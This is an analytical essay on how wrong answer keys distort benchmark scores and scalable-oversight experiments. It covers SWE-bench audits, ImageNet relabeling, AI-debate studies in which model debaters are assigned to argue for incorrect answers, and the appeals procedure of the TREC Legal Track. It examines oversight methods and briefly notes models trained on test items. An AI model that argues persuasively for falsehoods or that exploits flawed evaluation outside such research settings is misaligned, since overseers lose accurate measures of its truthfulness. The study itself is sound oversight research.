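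These percentages are shares of the whole test, but they leave out any faults that the filter missed among the other 445 tasks, because the closer reviews covered only the flagged ones. The engineers could also see the pipeline's analysis, although they formed their own judgment first. "Not broken" was not their most common verdict on any flagged task, which could mean that the filter was very accurate or that its flags influenced them.

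Some of the faults favored the models. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The agents put this figure at 4.1%. Such a pass is the coding equivalent of a shared mistake, and an auditor who looks only at failures will miss it.

### Why failures collect faulty items

A reasonably accurate model usually gives the right answer, so it is far more likely to be marked wrong on a miskeyed item than on a correctly keyed one. Miskeyed items therefore make up a larger share of its failures than of the whole test, and that share grows when the auditor keeps only items that many models fail.

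*Hard or Mislabeled?* measures this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which two separate groups of people had already relabeled. According to the more recent relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the photographs that a single network, ResNet-50, misclassified, 28% had wrong labels. Among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main group misclassified, 61% did. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labeled pictures of a single object, the kind that someone collecting hard images would want.

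The study expresses the relationship as θ = πc/f, which is the formula at the start of this section in different symbols. θ is the share of failed items that have a wrong label, π is the share of all items that have a wrong label, c is the share of wrongly labeled items that the models fail, and f is the share of all items that they fail. With the ImageNet figures, the formula shows that all 66 classifiers failed on about 21% of the wrongly labeled photographs and on fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled ones.

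The 61% rate among universal failures is therefore misleading in two ways. Applying it to all of ImageNet would overstate the proportion of wrong labels more than fivefold. Universal failures also include only about a fifth of the wrong labels. On the other four-fifths, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the original annotators and was marked correct.

The same caution applies to SWE-bench Verified. The 82 faulty problems show that at least 16.4% of the test is faulty. The audit's 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to all 500 problems, because the other 362 are the ones that o3 solved consistently, though some of those may also be faulty. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the model recalled from the project's release notes.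 On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate had reached 80.3% when OpenAI judged at least 27.4% of the tasks broken. At least 7.7% of the tasks must therefore have been both broken and passed by the best model, either despite their faults or because of them.

When models are more accurate, the key is at fault in a larger share of their disagreements with it. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test images have wrong labels, but these made up about half of the 13 to 36 images that survived the strictest screens. The classifiers in those screens seldom miss a correctly labeled image, so few correctly labeled images remained. A key with few wrong labels can therefore still cause many of the errors counted against a very accurate overseer.

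Selecting items by failure also changes how reliable a reviewer is. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, two language models that can read images checked photograph labels, and the researchers counted a label as rejected when both models rejected it. Human relabeling upheld 68% of the rejections on randomly chosen photographs and 83% on photographs that a group of eight classifiers had all failed. Yet the models were less reliable on the failed photographs, where they wrongly rejected about 14% of the sound labels, compared with about 3% on the random ones. A larger share of their rejections was right only because half of the labels on the failed photographs were wrong, compared with 11% on the random ones. An auditor who estimates e from failed items and s from ordinary ones will therefore get the wrong answer from the formula.

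Some test builders keep the items that models fail, to make the test harder. The builders of ImageNet-Hard kept images that one model misclassified in all 324 crops they tried. They removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* finds that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Such images accounted for 51% of the recorded errors of the best model in the study.

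Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic questions, is also on the study's list of benchmarks that current models had to fail. That selection rule would favor questions with wrong keys in the same way, though the size of the effect depends on how many keys were wrong to begin with and how well later review removed them.

### False alarms that were real errors

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, checked a sample of AI judges' error reports that their key had counted as false alarms. Their study tested whether language models judge their own answers leniently. They collected questions with source passages, had a model plant one false claim in the passages for each question, and had three models answer from the altered text. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages.

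The experimenters asked the judges to report any factual error, but the key recorded only whether the answer had adopted the planted claim. One question asked how recent changes by the SEC, the American securities regulator, had affected the reporting of leases. GPT's answer avoided the planted claim but credited the SEC's changes with the effects of a rule from a different body, the FASB. Grok flagged the error, and the key counted this as a false alarm.

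A human reviewer checked 25 apparent false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error other than the planted one. Two came from mistakes in the key, and one was unclear. GPT-5.4, one of the three models under test, had produced the key. The reviewer also checked 54 cases where the judge and the key agreed, and upheld 52. So the key's faults were concentrated in the disagreements here, and the judges' precision was better than their scores suggested.

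Selvam and Ghosh present the review as evidence of why apparent false alarms occur, not of how often they are really false. They spread the sample over different kinds of answer and had only one reviewer, who applied a strict standard. None of the 25 cases was a genuine false alarm, but with a sample that small, the true rate of genuine false alarms could be as high as about 12%. The mismatch between the key and the judges' task was also unusually wide, because the key covered one planted error and the judges were looking for every error. Experts who try to list every flaw should miss fewer.

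### When review upholds the key

Selecting items because models got them wrong does not always produce a key with many errors. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers misclassified and that human annotators then judged to show a single object clearly. When one annotator labeled a sample for *Hard or Mislabeled?* without seeing any model's output, 10% of the 140 images that the annotator could decide had wrong labels, which is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole. AdVQA is a set of questions about pictures that its builders kept because they fooled models, after removing those that annotators judged invalid. Its rate of disputed answers was 10.5%, against 19.2% for the ordinary set that the researchers compared it with. Checking items carefully after selection seems able to remove most of the extra errors.

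Reviewers can also be too quick to reject a key. On a random sample of 292 ImageNet photographs, the later human relabeling agreed with only 36% of the earlier relabeling's rejections. The earlier raters accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed, whereas the later annotators drew a box around each object they noticed. Either group could be wrong in a particular case, so a reviewer's rejection of a label doesn't prove that the label is wrong. In the argument classification study described earlier, too, most of the disagreements that the researchers reviewed turned out to be the models' errors.

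The best evidence from an oversight experiment also suggests that the key was fairly good. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated the keyed answer as incorrect on about 3% of items. Judges disagreed with the key on far more items than that, so the key would have been at fault in only a small minority of the disagreements.

### Who is checking the key?

A developer has an interest in finding faults in a test that its model fails. OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified problems to review based on o3's failures, so each fault the engineers found excused one of those failures. Searching harder for faults where the model lost points than where it gained them biases the result, even if everyone acts in good faith.

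OpenAI also published findings that count against its own models, including evidence that GPT-5.2 had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. On SWE-bench Pro, it reported that some tests let incomplete solutions pass. These findings make it harder to dismiss the audits as excuses, although the exact percentages would be more convincing coming from an independent team.

FrontierMath has a different conflict of interest. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the test's 300 core problems and has access to the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI, not OpenAI, made the corrections, and had to abandon its own estimate of 7% in the process.

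The people who build a test have the opposite incentive, since a high error rate reflects badly on their work. Builders estimated error rates of 7% for FrontierMath and 14.7% for ImageNet-Hard, while later reviews reported 42% and 32%. These gaps don't measure bias, because the definitions of an error differed, but they are a reason to check a builder's estimate of e independently before using it in the formula.

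## What have oversight experiments done with disputed answers?

The best-known oversight experiments count any answer that conflicts with the key as an error. Some researchers screened their questions beforehand, and some reviewed the errors afterwards to find out what went wrong, but their published accuracies still measure agreement with the original key.

Bowman and colleagues scored their participants against a fixed answer key instead of having experts make the final evaluation. The participants discussed each question with a chat model and then chose an option. With the model's help, they did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. An expert reading the conversations might have noticed when a participant was right to disagree with the key. Without that review, a participant who worked out with the model that the recorded answer was wrong would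 still lose the point.

### Screening the questions first

Michael and colleagues took more care over the answer key. They required unanimous agreement from annotators with unlimited reading time, using three annotators for 59% of the questions and five for the rest. To get hard questions, they also kept only those that most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story.

Selecting questions that hurried readers fail tends to collect faulty ones, for the reasons given in the last section, while requiring careful readers to agree with the key removes them. This second screen catches slips well but often misses mistakes that readers are likely to make too. Suppose that 8% of items are miskeyed and that a careful reader agrees with a sound key 90% of the time and with a wrong one 40% of the time. If the readers err independently, requiring three of them to agree with the key cuts the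 miskeyed share to under 1%. But if readers repeat the question writer's mistake 80% of the time, the share falls only to about 6%.

Some faults remained in the answer key. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' survey ratings of the keyed answers to estimate that even an ideal judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time. They counted each "totally ambiguous" rating as a 50% chance of agreement, and noted that the true ceiling could be higher because people can often guess what the question writer intended. Judges scored 84% in debates between people, which is 16 points below a perfect score but only 8.5 points below the estimated ceiling.

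This survey is unusual because it covered debates in which the judge was marked right as well as those in which the judge was marked wrong. The raters weren't neutral, since they had just argued for one of the answers and had seen the key's answer. But they knew the story, and their ratings are the closest thing in these experiments to a direct estimate of e.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, applied a stricter version of the same screen to QuALITY. They kept a question only if all the annotators with unlimited time chose the key's answer and rated the question answerable and unambiguous, and if the answer the annotators voted for matched the one the question writer had marked. For the experiments with human judges, they then read every question with its two answer options and removed those that made no sense with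 only two, such as questions where one option was "all of the above".

They also kept the key away from their judges. They chose 21 of 30 recruits based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their answers, not how often they matched the key, and gave no feedback after the initial training. The judges in the earlier experiment saw the keyed answer after every debate, so they had more chance to learn its patterns. However, selecting judges who agree with each other may exclude someone who is right when the others are wrong.

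### What the researchers found in the errors

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge had disagreed with the answer key, and they tagged the causes. One tag, listed under "data errors", covered questions with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong keyed answer. They applied it to 13% of those debates and 4% of those consultancies.

Those percentages are three of 24 debates and one of 25 consultancies, too few to show that debate produces more correct dissents. If all four judges were right, debate's accuracy would rise from 84.4% to 86.4% and consultancy's from 74.0% to 75.0%, though correcting only the recorded errors introduces its own bias. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect, since a consultant assigned the keyed answer has no reason to mention the case against it.

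This kind of error analysis leaves out flawed questions on which the judge was marked correct, as happened in one debate about a science-fiction story called *Rx*. The question asked for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors, and the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". In the story, the two services represent medicine and surgery. The debater assigned to "Blood, Brain" began by telling the judge that neither answer was correct, quoted the passage, and then discussed what the question writer might have been thinking. The judge, who was deeply confused by this point, put 60% on "Unknown" and was marked correct. The true answer had come out in the first round, but the judge could not choose it. The case is known only because Michael and colleagues chose to publish the transcript.

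In Khan and colleagues' main test, human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They disagreed with the answer key 161 times, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each disagreement, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. In 67% of the debates marked wrong, the debater defending the key's answer had chosen poor quotes. In 74% of the consultancies marked wrong, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a consultant who was arguing against the key's answer.

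None of their 13 categories covers a wrong key. The closest is "correct answer is implicit", for answers that require large inferences or guesses beyond the text. They applied it to 14% of the wrong debates and 4% of the wrong consultancies. Saying that an answer requires a guess beyond the text may be close to saying that the text doesn't support it.

There may have been no mistakes in the key to report. When Khan and colleagues pooled six judges' verdicts on the same debate question, weighted by confidence, agreement with the key rose to as much as 98%, or all but about one of the 47 questions. If the key had contained several mistakes that judges could recognize, the pooled verdicts should have disagreed with it more often. But pooling can't reveal mistakes that the judges shared with the question writers. And with about 20 verdicts per question, a single wrong answer in the key that most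 judges rejected could account for as many as an eighth of the 161 errors.

The published error analysis also leaves out some of the most informative disagreements, because it covers only the human judges, who never saw the story. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the full story as a reference point, and it agreed with the key 92.5% of the time. The key is more likely to be wrong when a judge this accurate disagrees with it than when a less accurate judge does.

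### The key decides who counts as honest

In both experiments, the "honest" or "correct" debater is whoever was assigned the keyed answer. When the key is wrong, that debater is defending a false answer and will probably struggle to find good quotes for it. A reviewer who trusts the key could easily attribute the result to the honest debater's poor use of evidence, which was the most common cause of wrong debates in both studies (46% in the first and 67% in the second).

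The key was probably right in most of those cases. Khan and colleagues often found a passage that clearly proved the keyed answer but that the debater had failed to quote, which is hard to explain if the key was wrong. But a list of causes that assumes the key is right has few categories for cases where the key is wrong.

Khan and colleagues also tried to improve their model judges by showing them earlier debates together with the keyed answers. One variant used only debates that human judges had "got wrong", which the researchers expected to be more instructive. These examples came from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected, where about one wrong verdict in eight involved a bad question. Up to four such debates worked about as well as ordinary ones, but with more than four, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy began to decline. The examples may just have been too difficult, but wrong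 keys are also overrepresented among verdicts marked as human errors, and the model was being taught to follow the key every time.

### Nine sets of questions and 24 transcripts

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, using language models as judges as well as debaters. They took 128 questions from each set and, like Bowman and colleagues, replaced the experts with fixed labels. The labels had very different origins:

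- PrOntoQA is a set of artificial logic puzzles, and a program generates the answers from stated rules. These should be about as reliable as a key can be.
- For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers had a model write 32 short programs per question. They took as the correct option a program whose result matched the recorded answer, and as the incorrect option one whose result didn't. If the recorded number was wrong, a sound program could therefore end up as the "incorrect" option.
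- For QuALITY they reused a set of 400 questions that Khan and colleagues had screened. Any mistake that survived the screening therefore carried over, so the two experiments do not check each other's key.

They did exclude one subject from MMLU, business ethics, because Khan and colleagues had found that it lacked clearly correct and incorrect answers.

Reducing the questions to two options made correct dissent even rarer. When questions had several options, Kenton and colleagues kept the keyed answer and one other chosen at random. If the key to a four-option question is wrong and the true answer is among the other three, the true answer has only a one-in-three chance of being kept. Otherwise both options are wrong, as in the *Rx* debate, and the judge cannot be right. The two earlier experiments instead kept the most tempting answer that the key marked wrong, which is more likely than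 a random one to be true.

To understand why debate failed, the researchers reviewed 24 transcripts in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had disagreed with the key. The key held up well in the twelve from PrOntoQA, where eleven of the errors were logical mistakes by the judge and one was due to weak debating. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to tempt people and models into repeating common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous, and what the researchers call the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to support the assigned answer.

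If a question has two reasonable readings, arguing for one isn't obviously dishonest, and a judge who accepts it hasn't obviously made a mistake. These six cases are neither correct dissents nor clear evidence that debate misled the judge. A sample of twelve can't establish how common such questions are in TruthfulQA, and the one-half share that Kenton and colleagues found applies only to the judge's recorded errors. They used the review to explain the failures without changing the scores.

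A faulty key could have a larger effect on another of their results. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, and in open debate a second model has to argue against that choice. The researchers thought it especially important for a weak judge to notice when the stronger model has chosen wrongly, and found that judges did this much better in open debate. They counted a choice as wrong if it disagreed with the key, which happened on 16% of the questions that came without an article or image. If 3% of those questions were miskeyed and the model was right about all of them, nearly a fifth of its supposed mistakes would be correct answers. On the miskeyed questions, judges would be marked wrong for correctly agreeing with the model and marked right for rejecting its answer.

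That is probably not enough to overturn the result, since most of the model's answers that differ from the key are likely to be real mistakes. But it means the advantage of open debate depends on the items where the key is least reliable.

### When experts changed their minds

One of the nine sets, GPQA, comes with a record of what experts did after they disagreed with the key. Rein, Hou and colleagues released it in 2023, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question, with an answer and an explanation. A second specialist tried to answer it and gave feedback, which the writer could use to revise the question. A third specialist then answered the revised version. The second and third specialists saw the writer's answer and explanation only after answering.

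The experts agreed with the key 65% of the time, or 74% when Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts identified in retrospect. The difference implies that the experts withdrew at least a quarter of their answers that had been marked wrong.

This is a reasonable way to find out whether a question has an objective answer. If a chemist reads the explanation and realizes she misread a molecule's structure, her original answer is poor evidence against the key. Otherwise, the low raw score would make the questions look more doubtful than they are.

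But the adjustment can only raise the experts' score by moving them closer to the key. Experts who had matched the key by a lucky guess, or by making the same mistake as the writer, kept the point, while those who read the explanation and still thought the writer was wrong gained nothing. If a persuasive explanation led an expert to abandon a correct answer, the adjustment would count the resulting shared mistake as an improvement. The 74% figure is therefore best read as a measure of how far experts accept the key once they have read the writer's explanation.

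The other 26% is not an estimate of how many keys are wrong either, because some validators may have been working at the edge of their specialty, and others may have made mistakes that they did not recognize or describe clearly enough to count. An expert's objection could change the question or its answer only during the feedback before revision, and the experts whose accuracy Rein and colleagues reported saw the final version after that stage.

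For one of their tasks, Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters the answer-key writer's explanation as a source text and had them quote from it. This makes a very hard question manageable for a weak judge. But the evidence in the debate then comes from the same person who wrote the key, so the judge has little chance of discovering any mistake that person made.

### Experiments since 2025

In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Recchia and colleagues told evaluators that a model was usually, but not always, right. They found no overall advantage for the protocols they tested, although showing arguments for both answers helped in one study when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were incorrect.

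The natural explanation is that people look for support for what they have already been told. But an evaluator who researches a miskeyed question well would also become more confident in an answer that the key rejects. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain the whole effect, and they could explain a good part of it only if they accounted for many of the system's recorded errors.

Google DeepMind's 2025 work on human-AI complementarity raises a similar difficulty. When people checked factual claims, combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. People relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was better judged when it showed only search results and evidence. Relying too much means following the assistant when it is wrong, so measuring it requires a standard of truth. If that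 standard is wrong, someone who was right to trust the assistant will be counted as relying on it too much.

The same confusion would do more harm when judges' verdicts are used as training rewards, as in the May 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

### Only the errors get a second reading

The three debate experiments all looked for explanations in the same place.

| Experiment | Verdicts against the key that the researchers reviewed | Verdicts matching the key that they reviewed for errors | Cases where they blamed the question or key |
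|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 24 debates, 25 consultancies | None, but debaters rated the keyed answer after every debate | 3 debates, 1 consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 161 | None | No such category |
| Kenton and colleagues | 24 debates | None | 6 ambiguous questions |

The researchers wanted to know why the protocol fails, so it was sensible to read only the transcripts marked wrong. Reading several hundred successful ones would have taken far longer and taught them less about failure. This method can also find cases where an overseer correctly disagreed with the answer key, but it misses cases where both gave the same wrong answer, because those were marked correct.

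### Has an assisted overseer outperformed the experts?

An overseer is more accurate than the answer key when they correct more of its mistakes than they make on correctly keyed items. If each item has two options and only one is right, the key must be wrong in more than half of their disagreements.

None of these experiments comes close to showing that overseers were more accurate than the answer key. Michael and colleagues recorded 24 errors by their debate judges. At least 13 of those would have to be correct dissents for the judges to have been more accurate than the key, and the researchers found three bad questions. Khan and colleagues reported none. Kenton and colleagues found ambiguous questions, but these don't favor either the overseers or the key. Bowman and colleagues showed that people working with a model could do better than the model alone or people working unaided, but not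 that they could be more accurate than the key.

Scores against an answer key cannot show that an overseer is more accurate than the key, because the key agrees with itself on every item. If 3% of the items in a two-option test were miskeyed, an overseer who answered every item correctly would score 97%, while one who reproduced all of the key's mistakes could score 100%. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges agreed with the key in all 36 of the human debates they judged. If any of those questions was miskeyed, the judge who agreed with the key on it was wrong.

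Screening the questions has the same effect on comparisons with the annotators. For both QuALITY experiments, the researchers threw out every question on which any annotator with unlimited time had disagreed with the key. Those annotators therefore score 100% on the remaining questions, and judges could at best have equaled them.

An overseer can still outscore experts who had no part in writing the key. An overseer who agreed with GPQA's key 95% of the time would lead its validators, whose adjusted score was 74%, by 21 points. By the 2e rule from earlier, a faulty key could account for that lead only if it was wrong on more than a tenth of the questions. Leaving chance aside, the lead would be good evidence that the overseer was right more often than the validators. Showing that the overseer was also right more often than the question writers would require someone to judge the disputed items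 without assuming that the writers were correct.

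## How have appeals against an answer key worked in practice?

Some kind of appeal is needed to decide disputed items without assuming that the key is right. One of the best-documented appeal procedures comes from legal search. In an American lawsuit, each side can ask the other for all its documents on a given subject, and finding them can mean searching hundreds of thousands of emails. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested ways to do these searches in its Legal Track.

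In the track's Interactive task, teams combined software with human judgment to find the relevant documents. The organizers scored them against human reviewers' labels, so the labels were the answer key and the teams were in the position of overseers. A team that correctly disagreed with a label lost credit unless somebody appealed the label and won.

### From first label to final ruling

Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009) describe one round of the task in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*. Eleven teams, eight of them commercial, searched 569,034 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents relevant to seven requests, called topics. One topic covered the destruction or retention of evidence, and another covered fantasy football and gambling on football.

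For each topic, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority decided what counted as relevant. Teams could consult the Topic Authority, for up to ten hours on most topics, before submitting their lists of relevant messages. The organizers then sampled messages for each topic. Law students, other volunteers or contract attorneys labeled the documents in the sample, using guidelines based largely on the Topic Authority's advice to the teams.

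Each team received these first-pass labels and its preliminary scores, and could appeal any label it believed was wrong, giving its reasons. The Topic Authority's ruling was final, and the organizers used the corrected labels to score every team on the topic.

The Topic Authority heard only one side of the dispute, because the procedure included no reply from the reviewer whose label was challenged. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) lists what a written appeal contained in the previous year's round: the current label, the label the team wanted, the reason for the change and supporting excerpts from the document. The Topic Authority knew which team was appealing and could agree to discuss the appeal by telephone.

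### How often appeals succeeded

In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) report that reviewers assessed 49,285 documents in 2009 and that teams appealed the labels on 2,976 of them. The Topic Authorities sided with the teams on 2,652, or 89%. (The rows of their table add up to only 2,970 appeals and 47,299 documents. Nearly all of the missing documents are probably the 1,980 that reviewers left unlabeled, for instance because they were illegible or over 300 pages long.)

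Appeals against a "relevant" label succeeded 94% of the time, and appeals against a "not relevant" label 84% of the time. The rate also varied by topic. Teams won 882 of 889 appeals against "relevant" labels on energy schedules and bids, but only 23 of 43 on football. The Topic Authorities overturned 29% of all "relevant" labels and under 3% of all "not relevant" labels. Relevant documents are rare, so if a reviewer wrongly accepts even a small share of the irrelevant ones, a large share of the "relevant" labels will be wrong.

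Teams used appeals very unevenly. Five of the 24 submissions came with no appeals, while the teams behind a few others appealed more than 90% of the labels they disagreed with. On Topic 206, about Enron's contacts with financial analysts, one team disagreed with 2,517 labels and appealed none. The only other team appealed about 50, a small part of its disagreements, and won almost every time. Hedin and colleagues concluded that the topic's scores were unreliable because many more errors probably remained.

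Appeals also exposed a fault that was visible only across a whole batch of labels. On Topic 201, about a type of commodity deal, one reviewer had marked 64% of a batch as relevant, while the other batches averaged 9%. Some of the documents were about football. The reviewer had apparently been looking for documents on any of the seven topics, and the organizers discarded the whole batch instead of sending it to the Topic Authority.

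### What happened to the scores

The organizers ranked teams by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines recall (the share of all relevant messages that the team found) with precision (the share of its submitted messages that were relevant). Hedin and colleagues list how many sampled messages had a "relevant" label before and after the appeals, which is enough to calculate the scores from before the appeals. The top-ranked team changed on three of the seven topics, and the table shows the old and new leaders on each.

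| Topic | Team | Share of its disagreements that it appealed | F1 before appeals | F1 after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 (commodity deals) | Clearwell | 17% | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| | Waterloo | 95% | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 202 (accounting rule) | Clearwell | 12% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| | Waterloo | 77% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 205 (energy schedules) | Clearwell | 10% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| | Equivio | 68% | 0.25 | 0.61 |

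The appeals altered fewer than 6% of the labels but produced these very large changes because some labels counted for far more than others. On Topic 202, each sampled message that neither team had selected represented 217 messages in the full collection. Reviewers had marked 41 of these sampled messages as relevant, which implied that both teams had missed about 8,900 relevant messages. After the appeals, only three were still marked relevant, so the estimate dropped to about 650 and both teams' recall more than tripled.

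One team's appeals could therefore help or hurt a rival. Of the sampled messages that only Clearwell had selected on Topic 205, reviewers had marked 417 as relevant, and the number fell to 157 after the appeals. Clearwell's score fell slightly even though the Topic Authority had granted most of Clearwell's own appeals.

On all six topics with usable scores, the submission with the most appeals finished first. Across all submissions, the share of disagreements that a team appealed correlated at 0.86 with how much of its possible improvement it achieved. Appealing may have raised scores, but Hedin and colleagues point out that a team that understands what the Topic Authority wants will both search better and choose better appeals. In five of the seven topics, the submission with the highest appeal rate also had the greatest overlap with the first-pass reviewers on which documents were relevant,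 before any label had changed. Equivio on Topic 205 was an exception, so appeals may have mattered more to its result.

In the 2008 round, teams appealed 966 labels, nearly all on one topic about the retail marketing of cigarettes, and won 79% of the appeals. On that topic, according to Oard and colleagues, the four active teams' F1 scores rose by between 28% and 38%. An entry with no team, which the organizers had pooled from another task's submissions, gained 6%. The ranking did not change. The top team, H5, rose from an F1 of about 0.51 to 0.71.

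A year later, different reviewers labeled a new sample for the same topic, with no appeals allowed. H5's old submission scored 0.51 against the new labels, and the five entries from 2008 again finished in the same order. The ranking evidently did not depend on the appeals, but the size of H5's lead did. The scores alone can't show whether both groups of reviewers made similar mistakes or the 2008 appeals moved the key toward H5's understanding of the topic.

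Leaving out appeals is risky too. The 2009 Batch task had none. For one topic, earlier labels had given an estimate of about 95 relevant documents in a collection of nearly seven million, while the new labels gave about 26,400. Most of the increase came from three labels that the organizers thought were wrong when they checked them. No system scored above 0.03 on that topic.

### Were the overturned labels really wrong?

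The 89% success rate may mean that teams appealed mostly real mistakes, or that the Topic Authorities were too ready to agree with them. Some critics doubted that the question of which explanation is right had an answer, arguing that relevance to a legal request is a matter of opinion that no answer key can settle.

In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) answer the critics with a game. They asked eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, which of 25 printed Ts were taller than they were wide, without a ruler. Some pairs of players agreed on only 12% of the letters, although each T's height and width differed by more than 5%. The players' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. The game doesn't measure how clear legal relevance is, but it shows that people can disagree a great deal about a question with a definite answer.

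To find out which kind of disagreement the appeals involved, Grossman and Cormack sampled up to 50 overturned labels in each direction for each topic, roughly 620 in all. One of the two read each document and judged it clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant or arguable. They expected most to be arguable.

Instead, they agreed with the Topic Authority on nearly 90% of the documents and found about 5% arguable. A contract attorney had marked an email that read "You owe $80 for fantasy football. When can you pay?" as not relevant to the football topic. A reviewer had marked another email, in which the sender said they would be shredding until 11am, as not relevant to the destruction of documents. One of the arguable documents was a message about a reality show that mentioned "manly Monday night Football" in passing.

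In the remaining 5% or so of cases, Grossman and Cormack thought the Topic Authority was clearly wrong. These cases were more common when the ruling had changed a label from "relevant" to "not relevant" (8%) than from "not relevant" to "relevant" (4%).

This is good evidence that most of the overturned labels were mistakes, but Grossman and Cormack were not independent. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for Topic 204, on the destruction of evidence. Cormack had taken part in TREC 2009 and worked at the University of Waterloo, whose team filed about half of that year's appeals. They acknowledged this lack of independence and published the documents so that others could check them.

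They also examined only successful appeals. Their estimate that about 95% of the first-pass labels were correct assumes that teams mostly agreed with the labels they did not appeal. That assumption fails for Topic 206, where teams did not appeal most of the labels they disagreed with.

Cormack checked 100 of the labels that Grossman had overturned on Topic 204. He disagreed with one of her rulings and found nine others arguable. Grossman then judged those ten documents again in random order, without seeing her earlier decisions. She reached the same decision on five, reversed three and called two arguable. All three reversals restored the first-pass reviewer's "relevant" label.

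Cormack had picked these ten documents as the most doubtful in the sample, so the result doesn't mean that half of all her rulings were unreliable. Nobody asked her to judge the other 90 again. If she had repeated all of those rulings, her consistency over the sample would have been 95%. On the doubtful documents, where an appeal is most likely to matter, a single adjudicator's ruling was not very stable.

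### Did software beat human reviewers?

In a separate 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack argued that technology-assisted review can be more effective and more efficient than having people read every document. The appeals complicate any attempt to test this claim with the 2009 labels, even though the teams and the first-pass reviewers judged the same sampled documents.

Only the teams could appeal. The reviewers started with a perfect score because their own labels were the key, and every successful appeal lowered it. If a team persuaded the Topic Authority to overturn a correct label, the team gained credit and the reviewer lost it. But a reviewer's mistake still counted as correct if no team appealed it. These errors bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on how thoroughly the teams appealed and how accurately the Topic Authority ruled.

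The result also depends heavily on the topic. Judged by the final labels, first-pass reviewers found 55 of the 224 relevant documents in the Topic 204 sample (25%) and 915 of 1,040 in the football sample (88%). Professional review firms supplied the reviewers for both topics. The best team's estimated recall was 76% on Topic 204 and 77% on football, but these estimates cover messages in the whole collection, so they are not strictly comparable with the reviewers' figures.

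Wrong rulings are unlikely to explain the gap on Topic 204. Cormack disputed or questioned 10% of the rulings he checked on that topic, and reversing the same share of all its rulings would raise the reviewers' figure only from 25% to about 28%. On Football, the result was the opposite, perhaps because every reviewer already knew the subject. A general claim that either method is better would need evidence from more topics, preferably from adjudicators who reviewed both sides' decisions.

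William Webber, an information-retrieval researcher, and colleagues raised a more general problem in a 2010 paper on reviewer error. Grossman and Cormack cite it as noting a large discrepancy between the preliminary and final results. Hedin and colleagues cite it in warning that their published margins of error account only for sampling error. The margins treat every unappealed label as correct, so the true scores could lie outside them.

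### Choices in designing an appeal procedure

Anyone who adds appeals to an oversight experiment has to decide who may appeal. TREC let only the scored teams appeal, and they had little reason to challenge a wrong label that worked in their favor. Competition partly reduced this problem, because when one team made the same mistake as the key, another team had often disagreed with the key and had a reason to appeal. For example, Equivio's appeals on Topic 205 could remove credit that Clearwell had gained from wrong labels. Competition could also help when two oversight protocols use the same questions, provided that overseers or debaters from both can appeal. But nobody would have a reason to challenge a mistake that both protocols shared with the key, so scores corrected only through appeals would still be biased by the credit given for such mistakes.

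A second choice is whether to limit or penalize appeals. TREC set no limit on the number, and a team whose appeal failed apparently lost only the time spent preparing it. This should uncover more mistakes, but teams with more staff can still file more appeals. A fee or a penalty for losing would discourage weak appeals, but it would also discourage an overseer who is right but unsure. After 2009, the organizers wanted the process to depend less on the teams' initiative. According to *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2010), the next round of the Interactive task assigned 10% of the documents to more than one reviewer and used their agreement to estimate and correct for errors, so some mistakes could be found without an appeal.

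The rules on evidence determine which mistakes an appeal can correct. In 2008, a team could appeal only if a label contradicted specific guidance from the Topic Authority or was plainly inconsistent with another label, as when two copies of a document were labeled differently. Differences of interpretation were not grounds for appeal. These limits kept the caseload down and stopped teams from reopening settled questions. In an oversight experiment, however, a rule that allowed appeals only when the key contradicted the expert's explanation would exclude cases where the explanation itself is wrong.

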